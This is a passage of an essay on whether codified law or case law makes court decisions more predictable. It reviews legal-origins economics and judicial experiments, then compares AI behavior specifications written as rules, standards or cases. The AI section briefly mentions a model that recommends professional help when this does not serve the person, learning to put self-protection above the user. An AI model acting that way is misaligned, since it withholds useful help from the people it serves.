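These results are strong evidence that state courts were not all moving towards one best rule, but weaker evidence that the law was unpredictable for the people who had to follow it. A Colorado builder could know the local rule regardless of how courts in Utah ruled. Niblett and colleagues accept that the law may have been settled within individual states. Across all states, 88 percent of the decisions followed the rule with its widely accepted exceptions, which is a high figure for disputes that somebody thought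 worth appealing.

Some states did give their own residents poor notice of the law. In 1999 Florida's supreme court let a home buyer sue an engineer who had failed to discover structural defects, although earlier Florida decisions had recognized no such duty. Judges also split more often over the disputed exceptions, with at least one dissenting in 19 percent of the decisions that applied one, compared with 9 percent of those that applied a widely accepted exception.

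The late increase in disputed exceptions is less certain than the differences among states. Courts applied such exceptions in only 57 decisions over the whole period. If there were no real trend after 1994, chance would produce one this strong about 7 percent of the time. The data for the early years are also incomplete, because the search missed many cases in which the court never mentioned the rule. Plaintiffs probably won those cases more often, so the early movement towards the rule may have been stronger than it appears in the data.

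Anderlini and colleagues argued in 2013 that the early decline in exceptions fits the dog-bite model and that the later increase fits their own, in which judges become more lenient as precedents mature. But one doctrine isn't enough to show which model is right. The economic loss rule also lies on the disputed border between contract and tort, and Niblett and colleagues would expect courts to agree faster on less controversial doctrines. A fair test would follow many doctrines and measure how well lawyers in each state could forecast the next decision. In 2020, Anderlini and colleagues still called the evidence on whether common law is more consistent "quite limited", and cited only the study of the economic loss rule and a comparison of courts in different countries.

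## Do common-law countries outperform countries with civil codes?

Since the late 1990s economists have compared countries to see whether those with civil codes fare worse, which a study of one doctrine in American courts cannot show. They concluded that countries whose law came from England protect investors better and have larger financial markets than countries whose law came from France. Critics then found serious errors in the original data and offered other explanations for the pattern.

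### Sorting countries by the origin of their law

In *Law and Finance* (1998), La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes, Vishny and Shleifer (who later co-wrote the dog-bite model) compared how the law protected investors in 49 countries. They sorted the countries by the legal family from which each had first taken its company or commercial law, even if it had since borrowed from another. Thailand therefore counts as a common-law country, although French law later influenced it heavily.

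Whether a country counts as common-law or civil-law is a separate question from whether it has a code. India counts as a common-law country despite its Contract Act of 1872 and its penal code. The Scandinavian countries count as civil-law countries, although they no longer use their eighteenth-century civil codes. The economists used Delaware law for the United States and Ontario law for Canada, so the codes of Louisiana and Quebec do not affect the results.

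"Law and Finance" compares shareholders' rights by giving each country a point for each of six rules that protect small shareholders against managers. One rule lets shareholders vote by mail, and another lets the owners of a tenth of the shares call a special meeting. Australia scored 4 on this "anti-director rights index" and Belgium scored 0. Belgian shareholders could not vote by mail, could not sell shares around the time of a meeting, and needed a fifth of the capital to call a special meeting. A second index gives up to four points for the rights of secured creditors, such as the right to seize collateral while a company reorganizes.

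| Origin of the law | Countries | Average shareholder score (0–6) | Average creditor score (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18 | 4.00 | 3.11 |
| French | 21 | 2.33 | 1.58 |
| German | 6 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Scandinavian | 4 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

The averages hide large differences within each family. The United States scored only 1 for creditors' rights, while Germany scored 3. The shareholder index also leaves out some protections, such as the requirement, found only in French-origin countries, that companies pay out part of their profits as dividends.

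A link between investor protection and large stock markets could arise because investors in large markets lobby for better laws. The economists thought that using legal origin avoided this problem. Most countries received their legal family through conquest or colonization, and former Spanish colonies that chose French models did so mainly for reasons of language and politics. Today's stock market cannot have caused a colonial power's choice of law in the nineteenth century, so the economists could treat colonization as a natural experiment that gave countries different legal systems for reasons unrelated to finance. But colonizers also brought schools, officials and languages, any of which could also affect the economy.

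### What the comparisons found

Ten years later, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2008), in *The Economic Consequences of Legal Origins*, reviewed a decade of this research, which by then covered up to 150 countries. They found differences well beyond finance. These are some of the gaps between French-origin and common-law countries with the same income per person:

| Measure | Range | French-origin countries |
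|---|---|---|
| Protection against insiders' deals with their own company | 0.1–1 | 0.33 lower |
| Efficiency of debt collection | 0–100 | 13.6 lower |
| Government ownership of banks in 1970 | 0–100% | 33 percentage points higher |
| Steps needed to open a business | 2–21 | About twice as many |
| Formality of the court procedure for a bounced check | 0.73–6 | 1.49 higher |

The evidence on economic growth was much weaker. Between 1960 and 2000, income per person grew about 0.6 percentage points a year more slowly in French-origin countries than in common-law ones. Over forty years, a gap of that size would give the common-law countries about a quarter more income per person than growth at the French-origin rate. But German-origin countries, which also have codes, grew faster than the common-law countries. The French disadvantage also shrank once researchers accounted for people's years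 of schooling in 1960. La Porta and colleagues accept that France and Belgium became rich despite their legal origin.

### Independent judges and adaptable law

La Porta and colleagues give two main reasons why the common law might work better. One is that its judges are more independent of the government. English judges gained secure tenure in 1701, after lawyers and property owners had joined in opposing the Crown. The French revolutionaries distrusted the old regime's judges, and Napoleon later made judges state employees. Independent judges should be better able to protect owners and contracting parties from the government, and countries whose highest judges have longer tenure do have more secure property rights.

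The other reason is that common-law judges can adapt the law to new circumstances, as in the models of evolving case law. Suppose a company's managers sell its factory cheaply to a firm they own, after completing every formal step the law requires. A judge can rule against the deal under a broad duty of loyalty, but may have to let it stand if the law contains only exact rules. This advantage comes from the broad standard, which a code can also contain. The 2008 article also cites the contrary evidence from American construction disputes.

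Neither explanation is about predictability. Independent judges are less likely to change a ruling to please a minister, but they are also freer to follow their own views. Adaptable law is by definition less stable. La Porta and colleagues ask how the common law's economic success fits with its "well-known judicial arbitrariness". Their data on courts mostly concern formality, speed and cost, which don't show how predictable rulings are, since a court may take two years to reach a result that both sides expected.

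The way countries copied French law may explain some of the poor results among French-origin countries. The American scholar John Merryman observed that when the French exported their system, they did not mention "that it really does not work that way". Judges in many of the borrowing countries followed the code to the letter, although French judges had not. These comparisons give every country equal weight, and France is only one of 84 French-origin countries. The results may therefore reflect the effects of importing a code without its surrounding case law and scholarship more than the effects of the code in France.

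### Did the researchers read the laws correctly?

Holger Spamann, who later ran the experiment on American judges with Daniel Klerman, checked the shareholder index against the actual laws. Spamann (2008) explains in *'Law and Finance' Revisited* that the original economists had defined the six rules loosely and collected the data without lawyers. Spamann sent questionnaires to leading lawyers in 46 of the 49 countries, compared their answers with the statutes and cases, and scored every country under the same 15-page protocol.

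Some of the original scores were inconsistent. Austria and Germany had almost identical provisions giving existing shareholders first refusal on new shares, but only Austria had received a point for them. Other scores were wrong. All but two of the 46 countries let small shareholders challenge fundamental decisions in court or make the company buy them out, but only 24 had received the point for this. Spamann corrected the scores of 33 countries, including 25 of the 30 civil-law countries. The United States fell from 5, the highest score in the sample, to 2, the lowest.

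The correlation between the original and corrected scores was only 0.53, and the difference between common-law and civil-law countries disappeared. The published version, *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited* (Spamann 2010), also reports that the corrected index does not predict the size of stock markets or how widely shares are held. More than a hundred published articles had relied on the original index.

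La Porta and colleagues replied in 2008 that correcting their mistakes and adopting clearer measures had strengthened their results. For one new measure, law firms in 72 countries described how their country's law would treat a specific deal between a company and an insider. This method is better because every lawyer answers the same question. Spamann accepts that the newer indices still favor common-law countries, but found that none of them supports the original link between investor protection and dispersed ownership. He also objects that La Porta and colleagues' revision of the old index includes changes that are hard to justify or too vague to replicate.

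The claim that common-law countries have stricter rules on insider dealing and disclosure has therefore held up better than the original claim about shareholders' rights in general. But many of these rules are statutes, as the law professor Mark Roe pointed out. La Porta and colleagues answer that the statutes grew out of common-law duties of loyalty and support private contracts in a typically common-law way. That may be right, but it makes legal origin a matter of attitudes to markets, which a legislature could express in a code as easily as in separate acts.

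### Were French-origin countries once ahead?

Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales raised a different problem in 2003. If legal origin causes financial development, common-law countries should have been ahead long ago, because most countries acquired their legal family before the twentieth century. Rajan and Zingales estimated the value of each country's stock market as a percentage of its national output. La Porta and colleagues reprint the averages:

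| Origin of the law | 1913 | 1929 | 1950 | 1980 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% | 68% | 53% | 49% | 130% |
| French | 66% | 77% | 13% | 12% | 74% |
| German | 57% | 78% | 10% | 22% | 126% |

On these figures the French-origin countries led in 1913 and fell behind later, which Rajan and Zingales called the "great reversal".

La Porta and colleagues responded by checking the figures for 1913, which showed Cuba with the largest stock market relative to its economy, at 219 percent. They found that most of this was bonds, and that without them the figure was 33 percent. The largest company listed there, Havana Electric, was incorporated in New Jersey and subject to its laws. Correcting Cuba's figure alone lowers the French-origin average from 66 to 47 percent, below the common-law average. Other sources also show Britain ahead of France before and after 1913.

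The economists admit that they picked Cuba and Egypt because those figures looked bizarre, and that a full check would find overestimates for common-law countries too. Still, if one small country can reverse the ranking, the sample is too small to show which group was ahead in 1913. A single country can also shift the 1999 averages substantially. Switzerland's stock market was worth more than three times its national output, and without it the German-origin average would fall from 126 to about 60 percent of output.

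Both sides agree that the gap between common-law and French-origin countries widened during the twentieth century, which an unchanging legal origin cannot explain by itself. La Porta and colleagues suggest that civil-law governments responded to war and depression by taking over banks and directing investment, while common-law governments regulated markets to keep them going. In their account, the second approach worked better in the calmer decades after 1950.

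This is plausible, but it means that neither system is always better. The article, published in June 2008, acknowledges this and predicts that another great crisis would push countries towards "civil law solutions". A few months later, the American and British governments bought large stakes in failing banks.

### Legal origin or colonial history?

Some critics thought politics explained the pattern better than law did. They argued that the families controlling large European companies allied with organized labor, won elections, and passed laws that kept outside investors weak. La Porta and colleagues tested this by looking only at autocracies, where no democratic majority could have chosen the laws. The French-origin autocracies still scored about 0.34 lower on protection against insider dealing, almost the same gap as in the full sample. This is good evidence against the electoral explanation,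 but it does not rule out other effects of colonial rule, since many of the autocracies were former colonies.

Those effects are hard to separate from the law, because nearly all British colonies received English law and nearly all French colonies received French law. In *Legal Origin or Colonial History?* (2011), Klerman, Paul Mahoney, Spamann and Mark Weinstein addressed this problem by using the exceptions, countries whose law did not come simply from their last colonizer. Mauritius, for example, kept much of its French law under British rule. The researchers found strong evidence that colonial policies other than law accounted for differences in economic growth, but their results for other outcomes were mixed.

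Their conclusion on growth carries some weight because Mahoney had argued in 2001 that the common law itself made countries grow faster. It also fits the finding about schooling. The 2008 article cites a theory that British colonies did better because their schools taught in local languages, while French colonial schools used French teachers and textbooks. But there are few exceptions to compare, and countries like Mauritius may differ from their neighbors in other ways.

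### Codes as protection against hostile judges

Benito Arruñada and Veneta Andonova question whether France would have done better with the common law. In *Market Institutions and Judicial Rulemaking* (2005), they argue that continental reformers limited judges' power in order to protect freedom of contract. English judges had been practicing barristers who represented merchants and landowners, and they had time to get used to markets as they slowly grew. On the Continent, reformers abruptly abolished feudal restrictions on land and trade. Most judges there belonged to the old elite and might have used any discretion to restore the restrictions case by case.

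If this is right, comparing England with France does not show which system is better, because each system may have suited its own country's judges. The relevant comparison would be between nineteenth-century France with a code and the same France without one, but nobody can observe France without the code. In a later version, *Common Law and Civil Law as Pro-Market Adaptations*, Arruñada and Andonova (2008) conclude that the common law has not been proven superior.

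Their argument bears on predictability more directly than the stock-market figures do. Hayek assumed that people could count on judges to share their sense of fairness. A French merchant in 1800 could not, so he had more to gain from a written law that required a hostile judge to enforce the contract. However, the argument rests on an interpretation of history, and the reformers also restrained judges to keep lawmaking in an elected assembly.

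Arruñada and Andonova add that countries leaving socialism chose statutes over case law. Of 30 jurisdictions that researchers once classed as socialist, the World Bank had by 2004 reclassified 19 as French or German in origin and none as common law. This is weaker support than it seems, because most of these countries were returning to their pre-communist legal families.

### From *Doing Business* to *Business Ready*

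That reclassification appeared in the first of the World Bank's annual *Doing Business* reports, which built on the methods of La Porta and his co-authors. The reports scored countries on measures such as how long it took to start a company or enforce a contract, and governments changed their laws to score better. According to the 2008 article, 55 countries made it cheaper to start a business or get a license in 2005 and 2006. The French government accused the reports of Anglo-Saxon bias.

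A study by Mathias Siems, cited in Spamann's *Empirical Comparative Law* (2014), grouped countries by how similar their *Doing Business* scores for investor protection were, and the groups did not match the standard legal families. Spamann also warns that researchers have at most 200 countries to study, that these countries differ in many ways at once, and that there is no second set on which to repeat a test. Such data can make some explanations implausible, but they can rarely show that law alone caused a difference.

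The World Bank ended *Doing Business* in September 2021, after reviews found irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. The 2018 edition, for example, ranked China 78th when it should have been 85th. These irregularities show how political the rankings had become, but they do not undermine the 2008 results, which used older data.

Its successor, *Business Ready*, first appeared in 2024. It scores written rules, the public services that support them, and how both work in practice, but gives no overall ranking. The first edition covered 50 economies, not including England, France, Germany or the United States, so researchers could not use it to compare the countries where the main legal families began.

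## Are court decisions easier to predict under a code?

The comparisons of countries by legal origin did not test whether people could foresee judgments. Researchers could test this by giving the same disputes to judges in countries with and without a code, who would each apply their own country's law. Local lawyers would first read the same case papers and estimate the chance of each outcome. Some disputes would have to be easy ones because, as Hayek pointed out, these seldom reach court.

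Suppose a landlord sues a tenant for unpaid rent in three imaginary countries:

| | Judges who rule for the tenant | Lawyers' forecast of a win for the tenant | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| Country B | 90% | 10% | 0.73 |
| Country C | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |

The forecast error is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, with a win for the tenant counted as 1 and a loss as 0. Someone who always answered 50 percent would score 0.25. Judges in country B are as consistent as those in country A, but the tenant there has no useful advance notice of how they will rule. Lawyers in country C know exactly how divided the judges are, yet they can barely do better than answering 50 percent every time. Researchers would have to repeat the exercise some years later to measure stability.

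They should also ask people without legal training for forecasts. Ferrer Beltrán, Fernández Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Certainty, the Private Sector, and Empirical Studies*, treat legal certainty as a fact about what people can foresee, which comes in degrees and can differ between groups. Importers, for instance, may know exactly which tariffs they will pay.

Nobody seems to have run such a test, but several studies cover parts of it.

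### One war-crimes appeal before 299 judges

In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2021) had 299 judges from seven countries decide the same case: 74 from Germany, 47 from China, 43 from France, 42 from India, 33 from Brazil, 31 from Argentina and 29 from the United States. They recruited the judges at training events and gave them up to 55 minutes.

The case was a disguised version of a real one before the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an army that he knew was committing war crimes. The judges had to decide whether this was enough to convict him of aiding those crimes, or whether a conviction also required that he had directed his help specifically at them. They received a statement of agreed facts, a brief from each side, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and one precedent, all in their own language. The last three documents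 came to more than 50,000 words, so nobody could read everything.

The computer varied three things at random:

| What varied | Versions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent | One against the general, one weakly in his favor, one strongly in his favor | Judges upheld the conviction 5 percentage points less often with the weak favorable precedent, and 6 points less often with the strong one, than with the unfavorable one |
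| Defendant | A hateful Serb nationalist or a regretful Croat | Judges upheld the conviction 9 points less often for the regretful Croat |
| Example used to explain how to enter a sentence | 10, 25 or 40 years | Each additional 15 years in the example lengthened sentences by about 1.5 to 3.5 years, depending on the method of calculation |

The strong favorable precedent was the tribunal's actual decision to acquit the general, with the names changed, so its facts matched the case exactly. The unfavorable one was a later decision in which another panel of the same court rejected that reasoning at length. Even so, a gap as large as the 6 points would arise by chance about 16 percent of the time if precedent made no difference. The defendant's character, which was legally irrelevant to guilt, seemed to matter more.

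Judges from common-law countries did not follow precedent more closely than judges from civil-law countries. All the Indian judges who read the strong precedent favoring the defendant upheld the conviction anyway. The American judges, who never received that precedent, upheld the conviction more often with the weak precedent favoring the defendant than with the unfavorable one.

The computer also recorded which document each judge had open. A longer version of the study, *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging Around the World?* (2020), compares the order and length of these readings. Countries clearly differed, and shuffling the country labels 100,000 times never produced differences as large as the real ones. But the two common-law countries did not form a distinct group, and five other pairs of countries stood out more from the rest. American judges spent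 the smallest share of their time on the statute, while Indian judges spent the second largest. How often judges mentioned the statute, the precedent or policy in their written reasons also depended on their country, but not on whether it had common law or civil law.

The highest courts' published opinions also differ less than the traditional contrast suggests. *New empirical study in comparative law*, a post on the website Conflict of Laws, describes a comparison of opinions from the top courts of England, France and Germany, with 40 from each court in the 1880s and 40 from each in 2007–2016. Most of the German opinions from the 1880s already cited and distinguished precedents. The researchers conclude that England and Germany differ only in degree.

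Documents and reasons show how judges work, but they are only indirect evidence of predictability. The American part of the experiment came closer to measuring it, because the researchers asked law professors what they expected. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn 2016) reports that the professors expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant's character. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent. The judges did not mention the defendant's character in their reasons, so someone who read only those reasons would have been misled about what to expect in the next case.

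The judges themselves were better forecasters, at least on average. The researchers asked each judge what share of their colleagues had probably decided the case the same way, and the answers averaged about 69 percent. Because 81 percent of the judges upheld the conviction, the average judge agreed with about 69 percent of the whole group, and with somewhat more of those from the same country. The average guess was 66 percent among the Indian and American judges and 70 percent among the others. The Argentine judges underestimated their agreement, guessing 71 percent when 94 percent of them upheld the conviction.

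### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment's main limitation here is that every judge applied the same foreign statute, so it compared judges trained in different systems but did not compare codes with case law. A French judge who is highly predictable when applying the Civil Code might be much less predictable when applying the statute of an international tribunal.

The common-law group was also small and varied. The researchers tried to recruit judges in England but failed, and India and the United States may be unusual among common-law countries.

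The finding on precedent is less conclusive than the published article's title, "No Precedent Effects", suggests. So many judges upheld the conviction that precedent had little room to change the result. The researchers estimate that the odds of upholding it could be up to four times as high with the unfavorable precedent as with the strong favorable one. An effect of that size would, for example, reduce the rate of upholding from 84 percent to 57 percent. Their claim that precedent matters little more than bias is also imprecise, because the data are consistent with precedent having more than twice the effect of the defendant's character. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) analyzed the Chinese judges separately in *Precedent and Chinese Judges* and found that they did respond to precedent.

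The judges in the experiment also had no reason to fear reversal, because they were playing members of the tribunal's highest chamber, and the precedents came from that same chamber. Chen and Frankenreiter's study of real American courts found that precedent had a large effect when it came from a higher court. Spamann and colleagues note that every American court respected the US Supreme Court's 2015 ruling recognizing a right to same-sex marriage, but that the ruling itself cited more than a hundred precedents, none directly on point. The experiment is more informative about precedents like those, which leave judges a choice, than about precedents from a higher court.

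### An index paid for by supporters of civil law

The *Index of Legal Certainty* compares the laws themselves. The Civil Law Initiative (*Fondation pour le droit continental*), a Paris foundation that promotes codified law, commissioned it as an alternative to rankings like the World Bank's. A team supervised by Deffains and Kessedjian (2015) wrote two model disputes for each of six fields, such as contract and employment law, and sent questionnaires about them to specialists in 13 countries.

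Fifteen general questions covered matters such as where the rule could be found and how often it had changed. They were nearly identical in every field except dispute settlement. Other questions were about the particular dispute. Some questions measured stability, and others measured how easily people could find the law, which helps them know the rules in advance. A country also earned points if its law was available in foreign languages, which helps investors but has little to do with how judges decide.

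The researchers first planned to give 10 points to legislation available in a collection and 10 to case law available in a collection. Lawyers and other professionals advising on the project objected that case law in a collection was still harder to use than a code, so the team cut the score for case law to 5. They may be right, but this was one of the things the Index should have tested. Instead, common-law countries lost points without any prior check of whether their lawyers could predict a judgment.

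In the unweighted results, France came first and the three common-law countries, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada, came last. Deffains and Kessedjian admit that the wording of the general questions "penalises countries whose legal system is too different from French law". They therefore reduced the weight of those questions to 25 percent, which changed the ranking for contract law dramatically:

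| Contract law | Unweighted score (rank) | Weighted score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6.8 (6th) | 8.1 (1st) |
| United Kingdom | 5.6 (10th) | 8.0 (2nd) |
| United States | 6.0 (8th) | 7.0 (5th) |
| France | 7.3 (2nd) | 5.3 (13th) |

The team chose 25 percent because the overall ranking stayed the same for any weight between 19 and 31 percent. This stability makes the choice less arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the ranking is correct.

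The final Index placed Norway, Germany, France and the United Kingdom in a group with high legal certainty. It rated most of the others satisfactory and put Argentina, the United States and Brazil at the bottom. The three common-law countries averaged 6.1 out of 10 and the other ten 6.4. The report concludes that legal certainty does not depend on legal origin. That conclusion carries some weight because the sponsor would presumably have preferred codes to score clearly higher. However, in many fields the scores rest on the answers of only one or two specialists. Jonas Knetsch, who contributed to the Index, later wrote a chapter of "critical feedback" on it for *The shifting meaning of legal certainty in comparative and transnational law* (2017).

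Siems, in *Comparative Legal Certainty*, objects that the Index relies on proxies. He would prefer that experts assess how legal systems resolve particular problems, which is close to the test described above. He also argues that the answer depends on what people mean by certainty. A short code that anyone can understand and a detailed body of law that answers every question may both count as certain, but for different readers. Siems finds no general advantage for either common law or civil law, and suggests measuring adaptability alongside certainty because lawmakers must balance the two.

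### Which law do businesses choose?

Companies from different countries can usually choose which law governs their contract. If codes made court decisions much easier to predict, careful businesses should prefer codified law.

Merchants do not consistently choose codified law for their international contracts. In the International Chamber of Commerce's arbitration figures, English law is regularly the most common choice, and its contract law is still mostly uncodified. Swiss law, which is codified, is also popular. The economist Stefan Voigt used such choices in a 2008 article, *Are International Merchants Stupid?*, to question the theory that common law is better for business.

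These choices show what well-advised companies believe about a law, but predictability is only one of their reasons for choosing it. They may pick English law because their lawyers work in English, or Swiss law because neither side is Swiss. Arbitration figures also count only contracts that led to a dispute, so a law clear enough to prevent all disputes would not appear in them.

### American uncertainty and German method

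The American law professor James Maxeiner thinks that lawyers in the United States have given up on legal certainty too easily. In *Legal Certainty and Legal Methods* (2007), he reports that they have regarded it as a childish illusion since the legal realists ridiculed it in the early twentieth century. In Europe, legal certainty is a general principle of law. The European Court of Human Rights requires law to be precise enough for people to foresee, with advice if needed, the consequences of an act "to a degree that is reasonable in the circumstances".

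England is also subject to that requirement, and its judges applied a very similar test in the case of the man who posted salt as a joke. So the principle does not distinguish countries with codes from those without.

Maxeiner attributes legal certainty in Germany to several methods, of which the code is only one. Judges learn to write judgments that set out a norm and apply it to the facts step by step, and they must justify the result. They clarify the disputed issues with the parties during hearings. The losing side can appeal on the facts as well as the law. Germany also has far fewer conflicts between federal and state rules than the United States, where lawyers may first have to work out which state's law applies.

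Maxeiner plausibly explains why an American lawyer might find German courts easier to predict, but compares legal methods and does not measure outcomes. The comparison also does not separate the effect of a code from that of the American patchwork of state laws, which England lacks even though it has no civil code either. Maxeiner presents the German methods as ways Americans could improve their own system, and does not claim that any European country has achieved complete certainty.

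### Did England's Sentencing Code reduce mistakes?

Studying a change within one country avoids many of the problems of comparing countries. Before 2020, judges in England and Wales had to find their sentencing powers in many separate statutes. The Law Commission's compilation of the legislation then in force, *Sentencing law in England and Wales*, ran to more than 1,290 pages. The version of a provision that applied could depend on the date of the offense or of the conviction, and Parliament had followed no consistent principle in setting these dates.

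Judges often made sentencing errors. *A New Year A New Sentence*, an article welcoming the draft code, reports that Robert Banks, who wrote a sentencing guide for practitioners, examined 262 randomly selected cases from the Court of Appeal in 2012. In 95 of them (36 percent), the Crown Court had passed a sentence it had no power to pass. With a sample of this size, the true rate among such cases was probably between 30 and 42 percent.

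The rate for all sentences was probably lower, because people are more likely to appeal when something has gone wrong. For instance, if one sentence in twenty went to appeal, and these included every unlawful one, fewer than 2 percent of all sentences would have been unlawful. Still, the appeal figure shows that trained judges, with lawyers on both sides, regularly failed to find or understand the law, and defendants would probably have done no better.

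The Sentencing Code took effect in December 2020 and gathered the main provisions on sentencing procedure into one act. It applies to people convicted from then on, even for earlier offenses, with safeguards against heavier penalties than the law allowed when the offense was committed. Judges therefore have fewer old versions of the law to trace.

The code mainly replaced scattered statutes, so it is a better test of putting the law in one place than of choosing legislation over case law. It should reduce unlawful sentences, but it leaves judges wide discretion within the legal limits. A burglar's lawyer may now find the maximum sentence more easily but be no better at predicting whether the judge will impose two years or three.

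No comparable count seems to exist for the years since 2020. Someone could repeat Banks's exercise with a random sample of appeals by people convicted under the code. They would have to separate errors about the code's original provisions from errors about later changes, because Parliament began amending the code substantially in 2022.

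## What does this history suggest for writing specifications of AI behavior?

Researchers have hardly tested whether codes make court decisions easier to predict, but they have begun to test whether behavior specifications make AI models' behavior easier to predict. A behavior specification is a document that describes how a developer wants its model to act. These models are large language models, programs that answer requests in ordinary language and increasingly carry out tasks for users. Developers use the specification to train the model and to check its answers. They can write fixed rules, leave questions to the model's judgment or collect decided cases.

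### Three formats

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, first published its Model Spec in 2024. It revised the text in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) explained that its general goals were "too broad to dictate specific actions in complex scenarios", so most of the document is more specific. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, divided it into 405 rules at five levels of authority. If rules at different levels conflict, the higher one prevails.

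OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes several kinds of guidance. Users cannot override hard rules, such as the ban on helping someone make a bomb, but they can override defaults. For example, the model should not normally insult people, but a user may ask for a comic roast. For gray areas, the Model Spec provides lists of considerations and a few worked examples, most of which pair a request with one acceptable and one unacceptable reply. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the acceptable reply provides it without first raising ethical objections.

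OpenAI compares this arrangement to a written constitution and case law. It argues that a constitution cannot anticipate every case, so a working system also needs clarifications and explicit rulings. Portalis said much the same about the French Civil Code. But OpenAI deliberately keeps the number of examples small, so the Model Spec contains far more legislation than case law.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies more on judgment. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that clear rules offer "more up-front transparency and predictability" and make the model harder to manipulate. They keep a few absolute prohibitions, and think rules make most sense where errors would have severe consequences. In other cases they "generally favor cultivating good values and judgment" and explain the considerations they want the model to weigh. In legal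 terms, most of the document is a set of standards with official comments.

One of their reasons has no close parallel in law. Askell and colleagues believe that training a model on a narrow rule can change its behavior on other subjects. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this doesn't serve the person, may learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. A judge who has to apply a bad rule in one kind of case does not become careless in others as a result.

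The third format is a collection of cases. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) began with 33 questions that people might ask an AI about the law, many of them from an online forum. In workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which facts mattered for each question and which of five types of reply, ranging from a refusal to a specific answer, suited it. A language model then varied those facts to produce new cases, and members of the public were to rate the possible replies. A model given a new question could look up the most similar cases.

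Feng and colleagues did not train a model on their case repository. OpenAI funded the project, but its 2026 account of how it writes and applies the Model Spec doesn't mention a case repository. It is unclear whether any developer has since used one in training.

### One request for legal advice, specified in three ways

Developers have had trouble drawing a line on legal advice, for example. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists a rule to provide information "without giving regulated advice", which covers fields such as law and finance. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models and gave GPT-4.1 an average of 79 percent for adherence to OpenAI's specification, but a lower score on this rule. In October 2025, OpenAI also reworded the part on legal advice in its separate usage policies for customers. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield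 for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that ChatGPT would still draft a contract if asked.

Suppose a tenant tells an AI model that their heating has been broken for three weeks, names the state they live in, and asks whether to stop paying rent. The model's developer could prepare for such requests with a rule, a standard or a set of cases. The wording of all three versions here is invented.

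The rule reads: "Explain the law in general terms. Never tell users what to do in their own legal dispute. Suggest that they see a lawyer."

The standard reads: "Give as much help with legal problems as is reasonable in the circumstances." Its comment adds: "The aim is to avoid serious harm that the user cannot undo. It is usually safe to state a deadline or draft a letter. Take more care where a mistake could cost someone their home, job or liberty."

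The third version consists of five decided cases:

| | Request | Approved reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A tenant asks how long landlords in their state have to return a deposit. | State the deadline. |
| 2 | A tenant wants a letter demanding that the landlord repair the heating. | Write the letter. |
| 3 | A tenant asks about ending a lease early but doesn't say where they live. | Ask where they live. |
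| 4 | An employee asks whether to resign before suing for unpaid wages. | Explain both choices, recommend neither and suggest a lawyer. |
| 5 | A shopper asks whether to stop paying for a faulty sofa bought on credit. | Advise them to complain in writing and keep paying for now. |

The tenant's question about rent is the sixth request. Under the rule, a reader can be fairly sure that the model will explain how the law treats tenants who withhold rent, make no recommendation and suggest seeing a lawyer. Some doubt remains even here, because a warning that tenants who stop paying often face eviction comes close to telling this tenant what to do.

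Under the standard, a reader can predict that the model will be cautious, since the tenant could lose their home. But a cautious model might either decline to recommend anything or firmly advise the tenant to keep paying rent until they have checked the local procedure.

The five cases make a flat refusal unlikely, and the second suggests that the model will offer to write to the landlord. They don't settle whether it will advise continuing to pay. The fifth case, which is also about withholding payment, suggests that it will, but the fourth, which is also about a step that could have serious consequences for someone, suggests that it will make no recommendation. The reader has to guess which similarity matters, as lawyers did after the case of the snail in the ginger beer.

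If the fifth case included one short reason, "because a late payment is harder to put right than a payment made under protest", the tenant could expect to be advised to keep paying. For a long time, the French Court of Cassation left out reasons of this kind.

For this request, the rule gives the best notice but perhaps the least useful answer, especially for someone who can't afford a lawyer. This is an inference from a made-up example. A developer could test it by showing each version to a separate group of people and asking each group to predict the replies to a hundred new requests.

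### How consistently do models read rules?

Training often relies on a second model to judge whether a reply complies with the specification. If such models give different verdicts under the same rule, the trained model receives conflicting signals, and a human reader is unlikely to predict how it will behave.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured this disagreement by asking five language models whether replies in real conversations complied with each of 56 rules adapted from an earlier constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to agree in more than half of the conversations.

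Rewording greatly reduced disagreement. The researchers had one model read each of five disputed rules in 12 ways, for instance narrowly or according to its purpose. They scored disagreement from 0, when all readings led to the same verdict, to 1, when they split evenly. A rule that replies must "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty scored 0.265, but only 0.027 after they changed the wording to "must not promote or condone".

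Much of the original disagreement probably had little to do with hard cases. A strict reader might say that a pasta recipe breaks the first version because it doesn't oppose torture, but nobody could think that it condones torture, which the new wording forbids. The new wording also lets a model stay neutral when asked about torture, which the first version did not. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues warn that greater agreement does not guarantee that a rule still matches its author's intent.

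They also left the text of some rules unchanged and told the five models how to interpret them. This usually reduced disagreement, although the best instruction varied from rule to rule. Lord Herschell gave a similar instruction for interpreting codifying acts in England. California's judges spent a century working out how to read a code that left the matter unclear, which suggests that drafters should include such instructions from the start.

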